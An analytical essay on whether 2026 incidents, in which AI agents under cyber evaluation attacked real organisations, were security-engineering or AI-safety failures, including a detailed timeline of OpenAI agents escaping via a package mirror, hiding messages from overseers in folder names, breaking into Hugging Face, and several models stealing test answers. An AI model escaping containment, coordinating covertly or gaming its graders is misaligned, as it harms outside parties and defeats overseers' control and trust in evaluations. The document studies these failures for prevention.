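# Are AI Safety Failures Security-Engineering Failures? The Boundary Between the Fields and Responsibility for Testing Environments

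## What is being classified, and what depends on the answer?

In July and August 2026, three AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, disclosed that AI models had attacked outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Each test provided artificial tasks and targets, but the models also attacked real targets, including a security company, the maintainers of an open-source project and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

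Observers disagree about what went wrong. Some see lapses in security engineering, the practice of building systems that withstand attackers, because a barrier was flawed or missing. Others see a problem for AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, because a well-behaved model would have left strangers alone with or without a working barrier.

### How testers measure hacking ability

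An *agent* is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or browser, that works through many steps without a person directing each one. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers run cyber evaluations before a release to learn what an attacker could do with the model and decide what protections it needs.

The most common format is the *capture-the-flag exercise*, which security professionals also use to train people. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes it, the agent receives a fictional scenario and learns that a piece of text, the flag, is hidden on another machine on the network. The agent must break in and retrieve the flag by any method it chooses. Anthropic began in February 2025 with a set of 40 such challenges. By July 2026, when it searched for runs in which a model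 could have reached the internet, it had 141,006 runs to review. Anthropic reported in a later alignment assessment that the runs that ended in real attacks took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Other tests are more elaborate. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must work through. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI was running when its models attacked Hugging Face, contains 898 tasks built from real software vulnerabilities. Willison (2026) explained in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the agent starts from a reported vulnerability and has to turn it into a working attack.

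An evaluation runs in a *testing environment*, which consists of the machines, network, software, instructions and monitoring used for the test. Its core is usually a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep what happens inside from affecting anything outside. *Containment* refers to all the technical measures that limit what a tested model can reach.

Isolation is rarely total, because agents need software to do their work. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a typical arrangement. Each run had its own container with a command line and other tools, and separate controls governed the network. Agents fetched software packages from an internal mirror, a server holding copies of public packages, so they did not have to contact the public internet. The mirror ran Artifactory, made by the software company JFrog. The sandbox therefore had a narrow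 opening by design, as the analyst Jessica Ji of Georgetown University pointed out to Gold in *What went wrong*.

The instructions set the *scope*, meaning the targets and actions that an exercise permits. Anthropic's prompts told its models that they had no internet access but did not limit where they could look for the flag. AISI's prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but it gave no rules for using the open internet. Telling a model that it has no internet access is also different from ordering it to stay off the internet. If the model then finds and uses a connection, it has broken no explicit rule, though it may have had other reasons to stop.

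Evaluations were monitored less closely than the stakes might suggest. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers through general monitoring of its systems, and nobody had built a monitor to watch that evaluation as it ran. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts automatically afterwards.

### Why testers take protections away

Released models come with *cyber safeguards*, which are filters and monitors that block hacking. Testers often switch them off, because with the filters running they could not tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a good filter. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all said they removed the safeguards to measure what the underlying model could do.

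Removing a filter does not change the model itself, so the model keeps its alignment training, which is meant to make it act as developers and users intend. Anthropic stressed that its models in the July incidents had kept their safety training and were not the "helpful-only" versions it sometimes tests. AISI relied on the same distinction. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people online, because such instructions did not clearly seem necessary for models with alignment training.

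OpenAI's case is a little different. Its first disclosure, on 21 July, described the models as having reduced cyber refusals, meaning they would turn down fewer requests to hack (OpenAI, 2026). Willison concluded that without guardrails, nothing was left to stop the model from trying to break out. That is a fair comment on the filters, but a model that will hack on request will not necessarily hack a bystander. Whether training should have restrained the models is part of the dispute.

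The missing filters limit what we can learn about ordinary use from the incidents. Anthropic tested the cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, against the three incidents it disclosed in July and found that the classifiers would have blocked all three.

Internet access involves a similar trade-off. AISI allowed it so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. A range without internet access is safer, but tests there may underestimate what a model could do in the real world. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

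### Escape, misconfiguration and permitted access

A tested model can reach the outside world in three ways, and the summer's incidents include all of them.

In an *escape*, the model gets past a barrier that was in place. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection during ExploitGym. They got online by exploiting a *zero-day* in Artifactory, meaning a vulnerability the software's maker did not yet know about.

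A *misconfiguration* is a mistake in setting up the environment. Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, ran capture-the-flag exercises for several developers in an environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta used that connection to break into real systems. OpenAI (2026) noted in its 4 August post on outside testers that its model had needed neither a sophisticated escape nor a zero-day. Less is public about Meta's case. In a US Senate letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described a model that exploited a vulnerability at an undisclosed organisation after Irregular's mistake left internet access open.

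With *permitted access*, the operator opens the connection on purpose. AISI did this, and none of its agents tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI let them use the internet, but it had authorised attacks only on the simulated range, not on people online.

| Models under test | Date (2026) | Route | Operator of the environment | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, against Hugging Face | 8–13 July; disclosed 21 July | Escape | OpenAI | OpenAI, technical report |
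| Anthropic: four Claude models | One incident in January, three from April onwards; disclosed 30 July (three) and September (one) | Misconfiguration | Irregular | Anthropic, alignment assessment |
| OpenAI: models at an outside tester | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July; disclosed 4 August | Misconfiguration | Irregular | OpenAI, post of 4 August |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Disclosed 5 August | Misconfiguration | Irregular | Office of Senator Blunt Rochester |
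| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–28 July; disclosed 4 August | Permitted access | AISI | AISI |

Some cases are hard to classify. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The testing firm had allowed access to a few outside addresses so that agents could install packages. One of them was GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and the model used it to download the test's answer key. Nobody's systems were broken into, so the case raises questions about cheating and network rules more than about attacks.

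Many press summaries ignore these differences. The Claude models used a live connection that nobody had noticed, but CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* said they "managed to escape" their isolated environments, and the law firm Faegre Drinker wrote that they had "similarly escaped". Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, wrote that they had exploited weaknesses in their testing environments. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* makes the opposite simplification, with experts tracing both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to preventable weaknesses in environments that people had built. That description fits the unnoticed connection well, but it fits the OpenAI incident less well because that incident involved a flaw nobody had yet discovered. Whether OpenAI should have planned for such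 a flaw anyway is debatable.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned in August that conflating the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI events would lead organisations to make the wrong fixes. A stronger sandbox would have changed little at AISI, because the agents used a connection the institute had given them. A check for stray internet connections would have caught Irregular's mistake but probably missed the weakness in OpenAI's environment.

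### What kind of failure, and whose?

Knowing the route an incident took is not enough to tell what kind of failure it was. The clearest example is Anthropic, which in July judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By September, though the route had not changed, it had concluded that its models' behaviour was misaligned.

*Misalignment* is a model's disposition to act against what its developers or users intend, including against boundaries it has reason to recognise. *Reward hacking*, often discussed alongside misalignment, is obtaining a high score by a route that the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's models did this when they took test solutions from Hugging Face's database. In a *specification failure*, the outcome is bad because the model followed instructions that were wrong or incomplete. Someone who thinks Irregular's misinformed models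 simply did what a capture-the-flag exercise requires will favour this label.

Security engineers also use a *threat model*, which states who or what might attack a system, with what abilities, and what must be protected. The incidents raise the question of whether the threat model should have listed the tested agent as a possible attacker from the start. *Defence in depth* means having several independent protections, so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the environment.

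Outside experts have tended to treat the incidents as either security failures or alignment failures. Aviv Nahum, who runs the company Above Security, told Axios that they reflected "preventable security mistakes". Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, told Gold that there was now real evidence that misaligned systems will commit crimes unless strong safeguards are in place. The organisations involved mostly treat the incidents as both. OpenAI's technical report has separate chapters of lessons for security and for alignment, AISI is analysing its case from both perspectives, and Anthropic's August post describes a failure of operational security and two alignment problems.

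"Both" may well be right, but it doesn't explain how the two kinds of failure are related. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. It also holds that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers of protection fail. These positions are consistent, because the first is about what would have prevented the harm and the second is a standard for the model. But a sealed network or the ordinary filters would have prevented these attacks, and presumably a more careful model would have too. When several missing protections could each have stopped an event, showing that one of them would have done so doesn't establish that its absence was *the* failure.

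Responsibility for the incidents is also hard to assign. OpenAI ran its own environment, but the zero-day was in JFrog's software. In the Irregular incidents, Anthropic supplied the models and told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but Irregular had built an environment that gave them access. AISI, a public body, chose the settings, but two private developers had trained the models. Meta and Anthropic had nearly identical incidents but described their share of the responsibility differently. A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) attributed the company's incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic attributed its own incidents to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

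### What turns on the answers

The classification affects who investigates. After a break-in, forensic specialists trace which machines the intruder touched. To find out why a model attacked, researchers need to read its recorded reasoning, and they may rerun the model with altered evidence to see whether its actions change. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. The company and the two research organisations published their reports on 26 August, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

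It also matters which staff see the early signs and how they interpret them. On 27 June, eleven days before the escape began, a security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run. The agents were using the package mirror as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, after a further compromise of the mirror, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognize the significance of the messages between agents.

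The fix depends on whether the environment or the model was at fault. If it was the environment, the operator can close connections and monitor runs live. If it was the model, the developer has to examine its training because, as Anthropic conceded, containment does not address why a model took such actions. Relying on training alone also has a weakness, and AISI now advises that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

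Reporting depends on the label too. A break-in has victims, who may not know about it. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face, which did notice the attack against it, reported it to law enforcement before anyone had identified OpenAI's models as the source. Lowenstein Sandler pointed to computer-trespass laws for the OpenAI and Anthropic events, and to a breach of GitHub's terms of service for the AISI event. Victim notification and law enforcement are poorly suited to discoveries about a model's dispositions, because a model can show a dangerous tendency in a simulation that has no victim. Developers usually describe troubling behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests.

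Liability is also at issue. ComplexDiscovery noted that it would depend on the contracts between the developers and their evaluators, the facts of each incident and the applicable law. Those contracts are not public, and they may be of little help to the organisations that the Claude models broke into. Lowenstein Sandler placed the three victims disclosed in July outside the contractual chain.

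## How do the two fields draw the line between safety and security?

Engineers disagreed about the boundary between safety and security long before anyone tested AI agents. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) described the relationship between the two as much debated. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared definitions of the two terms from the power grid, nuclear power and telecommunications and found them inconsistent and overlapping. Chinese engineers have long used one word, *anquan*, for both ideas, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) argues that this makes risk reviews and requirements documents ambiguous.

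Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that AI researchers use "safety" as an umbrella term for a wide range of harms, including harms that older engineering fields would classify as security problems. Some security specialists instead treat AI safety as a part of AI security. Someone who calls a break-in by an AI agent a safety failure may therefore mean only that an AI system did harm, or may be denying that the event was an attack.

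### An invented case: the grading server

To compare the competing definitions, suppose a developer evaluates an agent on programming tasks. The agent works in a sandbox without internet access and sends each answer to a grading server, a separate machine that holds the correct answers and records the scores. The server requires a password for everything except submissions, but the program that receives submissions has a flaw. The developer instructs the agent to get the highest possible score, without mentioning the server.

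Partway through, the agent finds the flaw, gets into the server, copies the answers and earns a perfect score. The break-in affects nobody outside the company, but it gives the developer a false measure of the agent's ability, which the developer may rely on when deciding how to release the model.

### Accidents and attacks

The most familiar criterion is intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

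Their example is sending a message. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and the receiver recomputes it to detect errors. But an intelligent attacker can change the message and attach a new checksum to match. To stop this, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Intent matters in practice because protection that is adequate against accidents can fail completely against an opponent who adapts to it.

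The grading-server case can satisfy both definitions because they refer to the intentions of different parties. In the safety definition, harm is naturally read as "unintended" if the people who built or used the system did not want it. The developer did not want the answer key stolen, so the break-in is a safety failure. In the security definition, an attack is "intentional" if the attacker meant to carry it out. The agent found a flaw and used it to take the password-protected answer key, so the attack looks intentional.

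Lin and colleagues would probably classify this case as a safety failure. They list misaligned objectives among the causes of accidental harm, alongside software bugs and specification errors, and the adversaries they name are all human: hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders. But they also analyse attacks in terms of an asset, a vulnerability and an adversary, and the case fits that analysis well. The asset is the answer key, the vulnerability is the flaw in the submission program, and the only possible adversary is the agent. Anyone who denies that the agent is an adversary has to argue that software cannot have the relevant kind of intent, or that trying to get a high score isn't malicious.

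In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security*, a literature review, aviation researcher Karanikas (2018) argues that whether someone intended the outcome is a better criterion than whether they intended the action, because many accidents happen when operators deliberately do something that turns out to be a mistake. Investigators do not always follow this criterion. They treated the crash of Germanwings flight 9525 as a safety event even though the co-pilot had caused it deliberately.

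For the grading server, the outcome-based criterion favours safety if the agent pursued the score and the false measurement was a side effect, and security if misleading the developer was part of the plan. The agent evidently aimed to get the answers, but it is much harder to tell from a log of its commands whether it also aimed to mislead the developer, so the criterion does not settle the dispute.

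### The direction of harm

Other writers distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) describes safety as preventing harm that a system might inflict on its surroundings, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same distinction without mentioning malice. For example, it is a safety failure if a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, and a security failure if an outsider corrupts the car's training data.

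This criterion is useful in practice because investigators can often trace the path of harm without knowing what anyone intended. It also allows the same event to be classified differently for each party, so an agent's attack on strangers is a safety failure for its developer and a security failure for the strangers.

An agent's break-in to its grading server is hard to classify because the answer depends on what counts as the "system". If the system is the agent, the server is part of its surroundings and the break-in is a safety failure. If the system is the server, the agent is an intruder and the break-in is a security failure. If the system is the whole testing environment, including the agent, the harm passes from one component to another without crossing the system's boundary.

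Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet distinguish safety from security by both direction and intent. As Karanikas explains their framework, security risks are malicious and travel from the environment to the system, while safety risks are accidental and travel from the system to the environment. Karanikas objected that this leaves out malice that starts inside the system and accidents that start outside it, both of which occur. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her in 1984, and the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011 shows that the environment can set off a safety event. The agent in the grading-server case is more like the bodyguards than an outside attacker, because the developer put it inside the system and gave it tools.

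The direction of harm also helps explain why the two professions can disagree about how serious an event was. Qi and colleagues discuss the debate over jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its own restrictions. Critics point out that the bomb-making advice a jailbroken model gives is often impractical, so the danger to the public is small. From a security perspective, the restriction is worth protecting in itself, and breaking it is a failure whatever follows. A security engineer could call the grading-server break-in a failure even if the developer noticed at once and threw the score away. A safety engineer would be more concerned that the developer might believe the score and release a model with the wrong protections. Qi and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which an adversary defeats a security objective and the harm that follows falls within the scope of safety.

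An older proposal separates the fields by the kind of harm. The survey *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) quotes a definition by Burns, McDermid and Dobson (1992), who associated safety with absolute harm and security with relative harm. They defined a service as security-critical if its behaviour could cause relative harm, but never absolute harm, to resources for which its operator is responsible. On one plausible reading, an injury is absolute harm because it is bad in itself, while a leaked answer key is relative harm because it gives someone an unearned advantage. The grading server would then fall under security, unless a false score led to physical harm. Karanikas instead interprets the 1992 paper as separating safety from security by whether the bad consequences were intended, but the definition quoted in the survey does not mention intention.

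### Methods and professions

Rushby described safety and security as separate traditions with their own mechanisms. Security specialists developed kernelized systems, in which a small trusted core enforces access rules, while the nuclear industry relied on protection systems, which act when a plant leaves its safe range.

Zhao's more recent comparison shows how far safety and security engineering have diverged. Safety engineers look for hazards and ways parts can fail, and they support their conclusions with failure rates and evidence that they have covered the known hazards. Security engineers model threats, map possible attack routes and try to break in themselves. Their evidence is blocked routes, repaired vulnerabilities and controls that work.

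Qi and colleagues argue that the fields diverge because accidental failures are fairly stable once engineers know about them, while attackers change their methods and go for the weakest point. With enough data, engineers can estimate how often accidental failures will occur. But if a failure would happen by chance once in a million times, an attacker who controls its trigger can cause it every time. Security engineers therefore tend to plan for the worst case.

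The difference is large at the scale of modern evaluations. Suppose the flaw in the grading server did damage only through a coincidence with a one-in-a-million chance of happening in any given run. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. Over that many independent runs, the chance of at least one such coincidence would be about 13 per cent. An agent that reads error messages and tries one approach after another might find the flaw in a single run. The agent behaves like an attacker from the server maintainer's point of view, so the security engineer's methods are the right ones.

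The developer also needs to know how often the model tries to break into graders, and the safety engineer's methods are better suited to measuring this. Researchers would run the model many times under varied instructions and count the attempts. Assuming that the agent will always attack is a sound basis for designing the server, but it cannot show whether a change in training has made attacks rarer. If the fields are divided by their methods, the break-in belongs to both professions, and each would study a different part of it.

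Funding has followed the professional division. Qi and colleagues note that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded work on defending AI systems from adversarial attacks. A proposal to study agents that attack their own graders might not fit neatly into either programme, because the adversary is the learning system itself.

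### The engineering conception of AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the Engineering Conception, which defines AI safety by its methods and treats it as a branch of engineering. On this view, safety engineering has distinctive methods, and work belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies them to AI. These methods include identifying hazards, estimating how likely they are and recommending ways to reduce the overall risk.

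The idea has some appeal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find it suggested in work by Weidinger and colleagues (2023), who wanted a common approach for researchers concerned with present ethical harms and those concerned with extreme future risks. It also fits much technical research. For instance, studying badly specified rewards, which can lead a model to pursue the wrong thing, is a form of hazard identification.

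Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the conception leaves out work that plainly belongs to the field. Philosophers ask whether intelligent agents in general would have reasons to seek power, and policy researchers propose licences for models trained with large amounts of computing power. Both kinds of work aim to reduce harm from AI, but neither uses recognisable engineering methods. They also expect that funders and governments that adopt the conception would neglect such work, and that developers could then claim to be committed to safety while ignoring it. They single out harms from autonomous agents, for which they see no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

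Their objection concerns *safety* engineering, so it does not automatically apply to the claim that the summer's incidents were *security*-engineering failures. Security specialists do have a counterpart to the misbehaving agent in the trusted insider who turns on an organisation. But a similar objection could be raised. If the grading-server break-in were purely a matter for security engineers, they would fix the flaw, and nobody would have the job of finding out why the agent stole the answers when it could have worked on the tasks.

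Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer what they call the Safety Conception, which counts a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. This is a reasonable way to decide what to fund and whom to consult, but it is less useful for diagnosing an incident. Research on grading servers that agents cannot cheat and research on training agents not to cheat would both count as AI safety. If an agent cheats, calling the incident an AI safety failure therefore doesn't identify which of the two was missing.

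### The UK institute's change of name

In November 2023, during the first AI Safety Summit, the British government announced an AI Safety Institute to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. On 14 February 2025, it announced that the institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. According to Zhao, the government explained the change by saying that the institute would focus on national security, criminal misuse and related protective work. Zhao takes this as evidence that "safety" and "security" are used differently in English-language policy.

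The renaming seems to reflect a change in priorities. Officials probably knew of the distinction between safety and security before it, since Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that their own way of separating the two was compatible with definitions the institute was already using.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not discuss this change, but their argument can be used to criticize such changes. A narrower label can lead people to overlook harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and it can affect which experts a government consults. There had already been a similar dispute over the American institute's scope. Qi and colleagues describe a panel convened by the National AI Advisory Committee at which some participants worried about expanded definitions of AI safety, while others replied that the institute could not meet its safety objectives without a wider scope.

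### Safety and security as problems of control

Young and Leveson (2014) proposed a common method for both fields, STPA-Sec, which adapts a safety-engineering technique called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. According to Karanikas, they observed that safety experts concentrate on unintentional actions by well-meaning people and security experts on intentional actions by hostile ones. They wanted security analysts to study how the whole system is kept under control instead of examining components one at a time.

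An analyst who took this approach to the grading server would start with the loss to prevent, which is a false score that the developer believes. The analyst would then state the condition that prevents this loss, which is that the agent must not see the answers before it submits its own, and look for every way control over that condition could fail. The submission program might have a flaw, the instructions might reward only the score, training might have left the agent willing to break in, or nobody might be watching the server's traffic. At this stage it makes no difference whether the agent meant any harm.

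This approach is probably the most useful for someone designing the next evaluation, because it covers the flaw and the agent's behaviour in one analysis. It does this by not classifying the event, so an investigator who must decide whether to call in a forensic team or alignment researchers still has to separate the items on the list.

Zhao lists STPA-Sec among the established joint methods but warns against merging the concepts of safety and security. Zhao says specialists should first keep the two apart, then study how they affect each other. In Zhao's example, the makers of a self-driving car argue that they have a remedy for every identified hazard. An attacker could invalidate that argument by installing a false software update that changes how the car perceives the road. A reviewer who sees this only as a safety problem may ask for more hazard analysis but not for a threat model. If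 reviewers treat the grading server only as a security problem, they may ask for a patch without asking for evidence of how the agent behaves elsewhere.

### Where the criteria conflict

| Criterion | Proposed or described by | Verdict on the grading-server break-in | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident or deliberate attack | Lin and colleagues | Safety if the cause is a misaligned objective; security if the agent is an adversary | Whether software can be an intentional attacker |
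| Intended outcome | Karanikas | Safety if the agent wanted only the score; security if it wanted to mislead | What the agent was aiming at |
| Direction of harm | Qi and colleagues | Safety, security or neither | Whether the "system" is the agent, the server or the whole environment |
| Direction and malice together | Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet | Outside both standard categories if the agent is the system and is malicious | The system's boundary and the agent's intent |
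| Absolute or relative harm | Burns, McDermid and Dobson, quoted in *Assurance of System Safety* | Security | Whether a false score could lead to absolute harm |
| Professional methods | Zhao | Both | Which part of the event is under study |
| Engineering Conception | Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who reject it | Safety, as far as hazard analysis reaches | Whether engineering methods can explain the agent's conduct |
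| Loss of control | Young and Leveson, as Karanikas reports | No separate verdict | Which losses the analyst wants to prevent |

Most of the conflict comes from treating the attacker and the system under consideration as different things. *Assurance of System Safety* describes safety and security problems with the same three elements: something of value, an undesired event and an agent that brings it about. In a security problem, the valuable thing might be information, the event is unauthorised access and the agent is an attacker. In a safety problem, the agent is the system under consideration, and the event is harm to people or the environment. The two agents are usually different, but in the grading-server case they are the same, so a criterion that relies on telling them apart can't classify the case consistently.

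The dispute about intent makes this worse. The agent had intent if that requires only planning towards a goal and choosing means to reach it, but it merely optimised a score if intent requires understanding what one is doing and being open to blame for it. A security engineer can work without settling this, since a threat model can list the agent as a possible attacker based on its abilities alone. Researchers who want to correct the agent's behaviour need to know more, such as whether it recognised the password as a boundary. If it took the server to be part of the puzzle, specification failure becomes a better explanation and misalignment a weaker one.

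### Two counterfactual tests

Two further tests avoid the question of what to call the event. The *prevention test* is to ask which change would have prevented the harm. The *remainder test* is to ask which failure remains after someone fixes the other.

The break-in in the grading-server case required both a flaw in the server and an agent that would exploit it. The prevention test identifies both, because removing either would have prevented the break-in. The test is more useful for ruling out changes that would have made no difference. Stricter limits on internet access, for example, would not have helped, because the agent never used the internet. An instruction not to touch the server might have helped, and the developer could check by rerunning the evaluation with that instruction added. Investigators should consider only changes that someone could reasonably have made beforehand, which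 excludes never running the evaluation at all.

To apply the remainder test, suppose the developer repairs the server but does not retrain the model. If the agent again looks for a way in, it still has a tendency to attack the grader and will have it in every other environment. Now suppose the developer retrains the model but does not repair the server. The next model, or a human intruder, can still exploit the flaw. A failure remains after either repair, which is good evidence that there were two.

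The result would be different if the developer's instructions had mistakenly listed the grading server as a permitted target. The prevention test would then identify both the instructions and the server's flaw. If the developer corrected the instructions and the agent then left the server alone, the remainder test would show no failure in the model. The server would still need its patch, but the developer would have little reason to retrain the agent.

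The remainder test is harder to apply to a real model than it sounds. Once the server is secure, the agent may never try to break in because it sees no way to, even if it would still do so given an opening. To check, testers would have to build a harmless imitation of the flaw and run the agent many times, because its behaviour can vary between runs. The agent may also behave better if it recognises the imitation as a test.

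## What failed when OpenAI's models escaped and attacked Hugging Face?

The grading-server case involved one agent and one developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did something similar on a far larger scale, breaking into Hugging Face while trying to cheat the scoring of their own test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

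Those counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the METR and Redwood Research review published alongside OpenAI's technical report.

### How the package mirror became a message board

The events began in training, two months before the intrusion. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to get the files through the package mirror, one of the few services it could reach. The attempt failed but left a file on the mirror. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note there asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own.

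The agents did not need to break into anything to create this improvised message board, because the shared credentials OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write files.

By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through the mirror, and they used the board to pass on what they had learned. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

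According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI began training a new experimental model on 11 June that it described as "highly persistent". The model had access to the mirror and therefore to notes from earlier agents. An internal research model that fits this description later led the attack on Hugging Face.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used the shared password and another flaw, unknown to JFrog, to gain administrator access. They could then install their own programs on the mirror. Their activity continued until the mirror crashed under the load on 4 July.

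### The alerts of 27 June and 5 July

The security tool sent an alert about scanning on 27 June, a day after the agents gained administrator access. The responders who advised letting the run continue had seen that the agents were using the mirror to get into the rest of the network, but they apparently had no rule that made such behaviour a reason to stop an evaluation.

After the outage, an alert on 5 July led responders to an unauthorised user account and other signs of administrator-level control. They took the mirror offline that day. Over 5 and 6 July they withdrew the shared password from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and switched to a rebuilt server. The switch also erased the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

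This response would have been sensible against an outsider, whom a company can lock out and watch for. But the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt mirror came online.

### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

The agents rebuilt their message board on 8 July, this time by hiding messages in folder names. One agent had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

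On 9 July, agents broke out of their containers and gained full control of the virtual machines underneath. One agent tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and it then got out through the mirror. Agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. Modal's own platform was not affected.

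The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's processing software reveal secrets from the machine that opened it. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in, and that afternoon one of them ran commands on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one worker process to having administrator-level access in several clusters of machines. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

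Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs. According to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. The agents took little given how much access they had, which fits a narrow goal but does not make the access less serious.

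Much of the attack ended by chance when a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them but could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### How OpenAI recognised its own role

Hugging Face spotted the intrusion through its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous agent system whose underlying model was still unknown. The company's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own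 machines.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began to stop ExploitGym and, while tracing that attack, found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. On 20 July they told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's mirror in its own evidence.

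OpenAI's security team did discover anomalous activity internally, as the company's first public post said, but the alert came eleven days after the agents had regained internet access. The alert also concerned a separate attack that, by OpenAI's later account, did not contribute to the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked an outside company when it compared findings with Hugging Face.

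### The security diagnosis

OpenAI's chapter of security lessons recommends defence in depth to prevent, detect and limit attacks. The timeline supports this recommendation and points to more specific weaknesses.

The shared password explains much of what happened in May and June. It let agents write to the mirror, and the flaw they found on 26 June let them use it to gain administrator access. It does not explain the events of July, because OpenAI had already withdrawn it and the new message board did not need a password. The more lasting weakness was that supposedly separate agents still shared a server. Wijk and colleagues understood that the mirror's software was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate.

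The connection through the mirror was also a weakness. On 9 July the control on direct connections worked as intended, but the agent did not need a direct connection because the sandbox could reach the mirror, which was online so that it could download packages. An engineer who checked only whether the sandbox could connect directly to the internet would have found no problem. The check also had to cover every service that the sandbox could reach.

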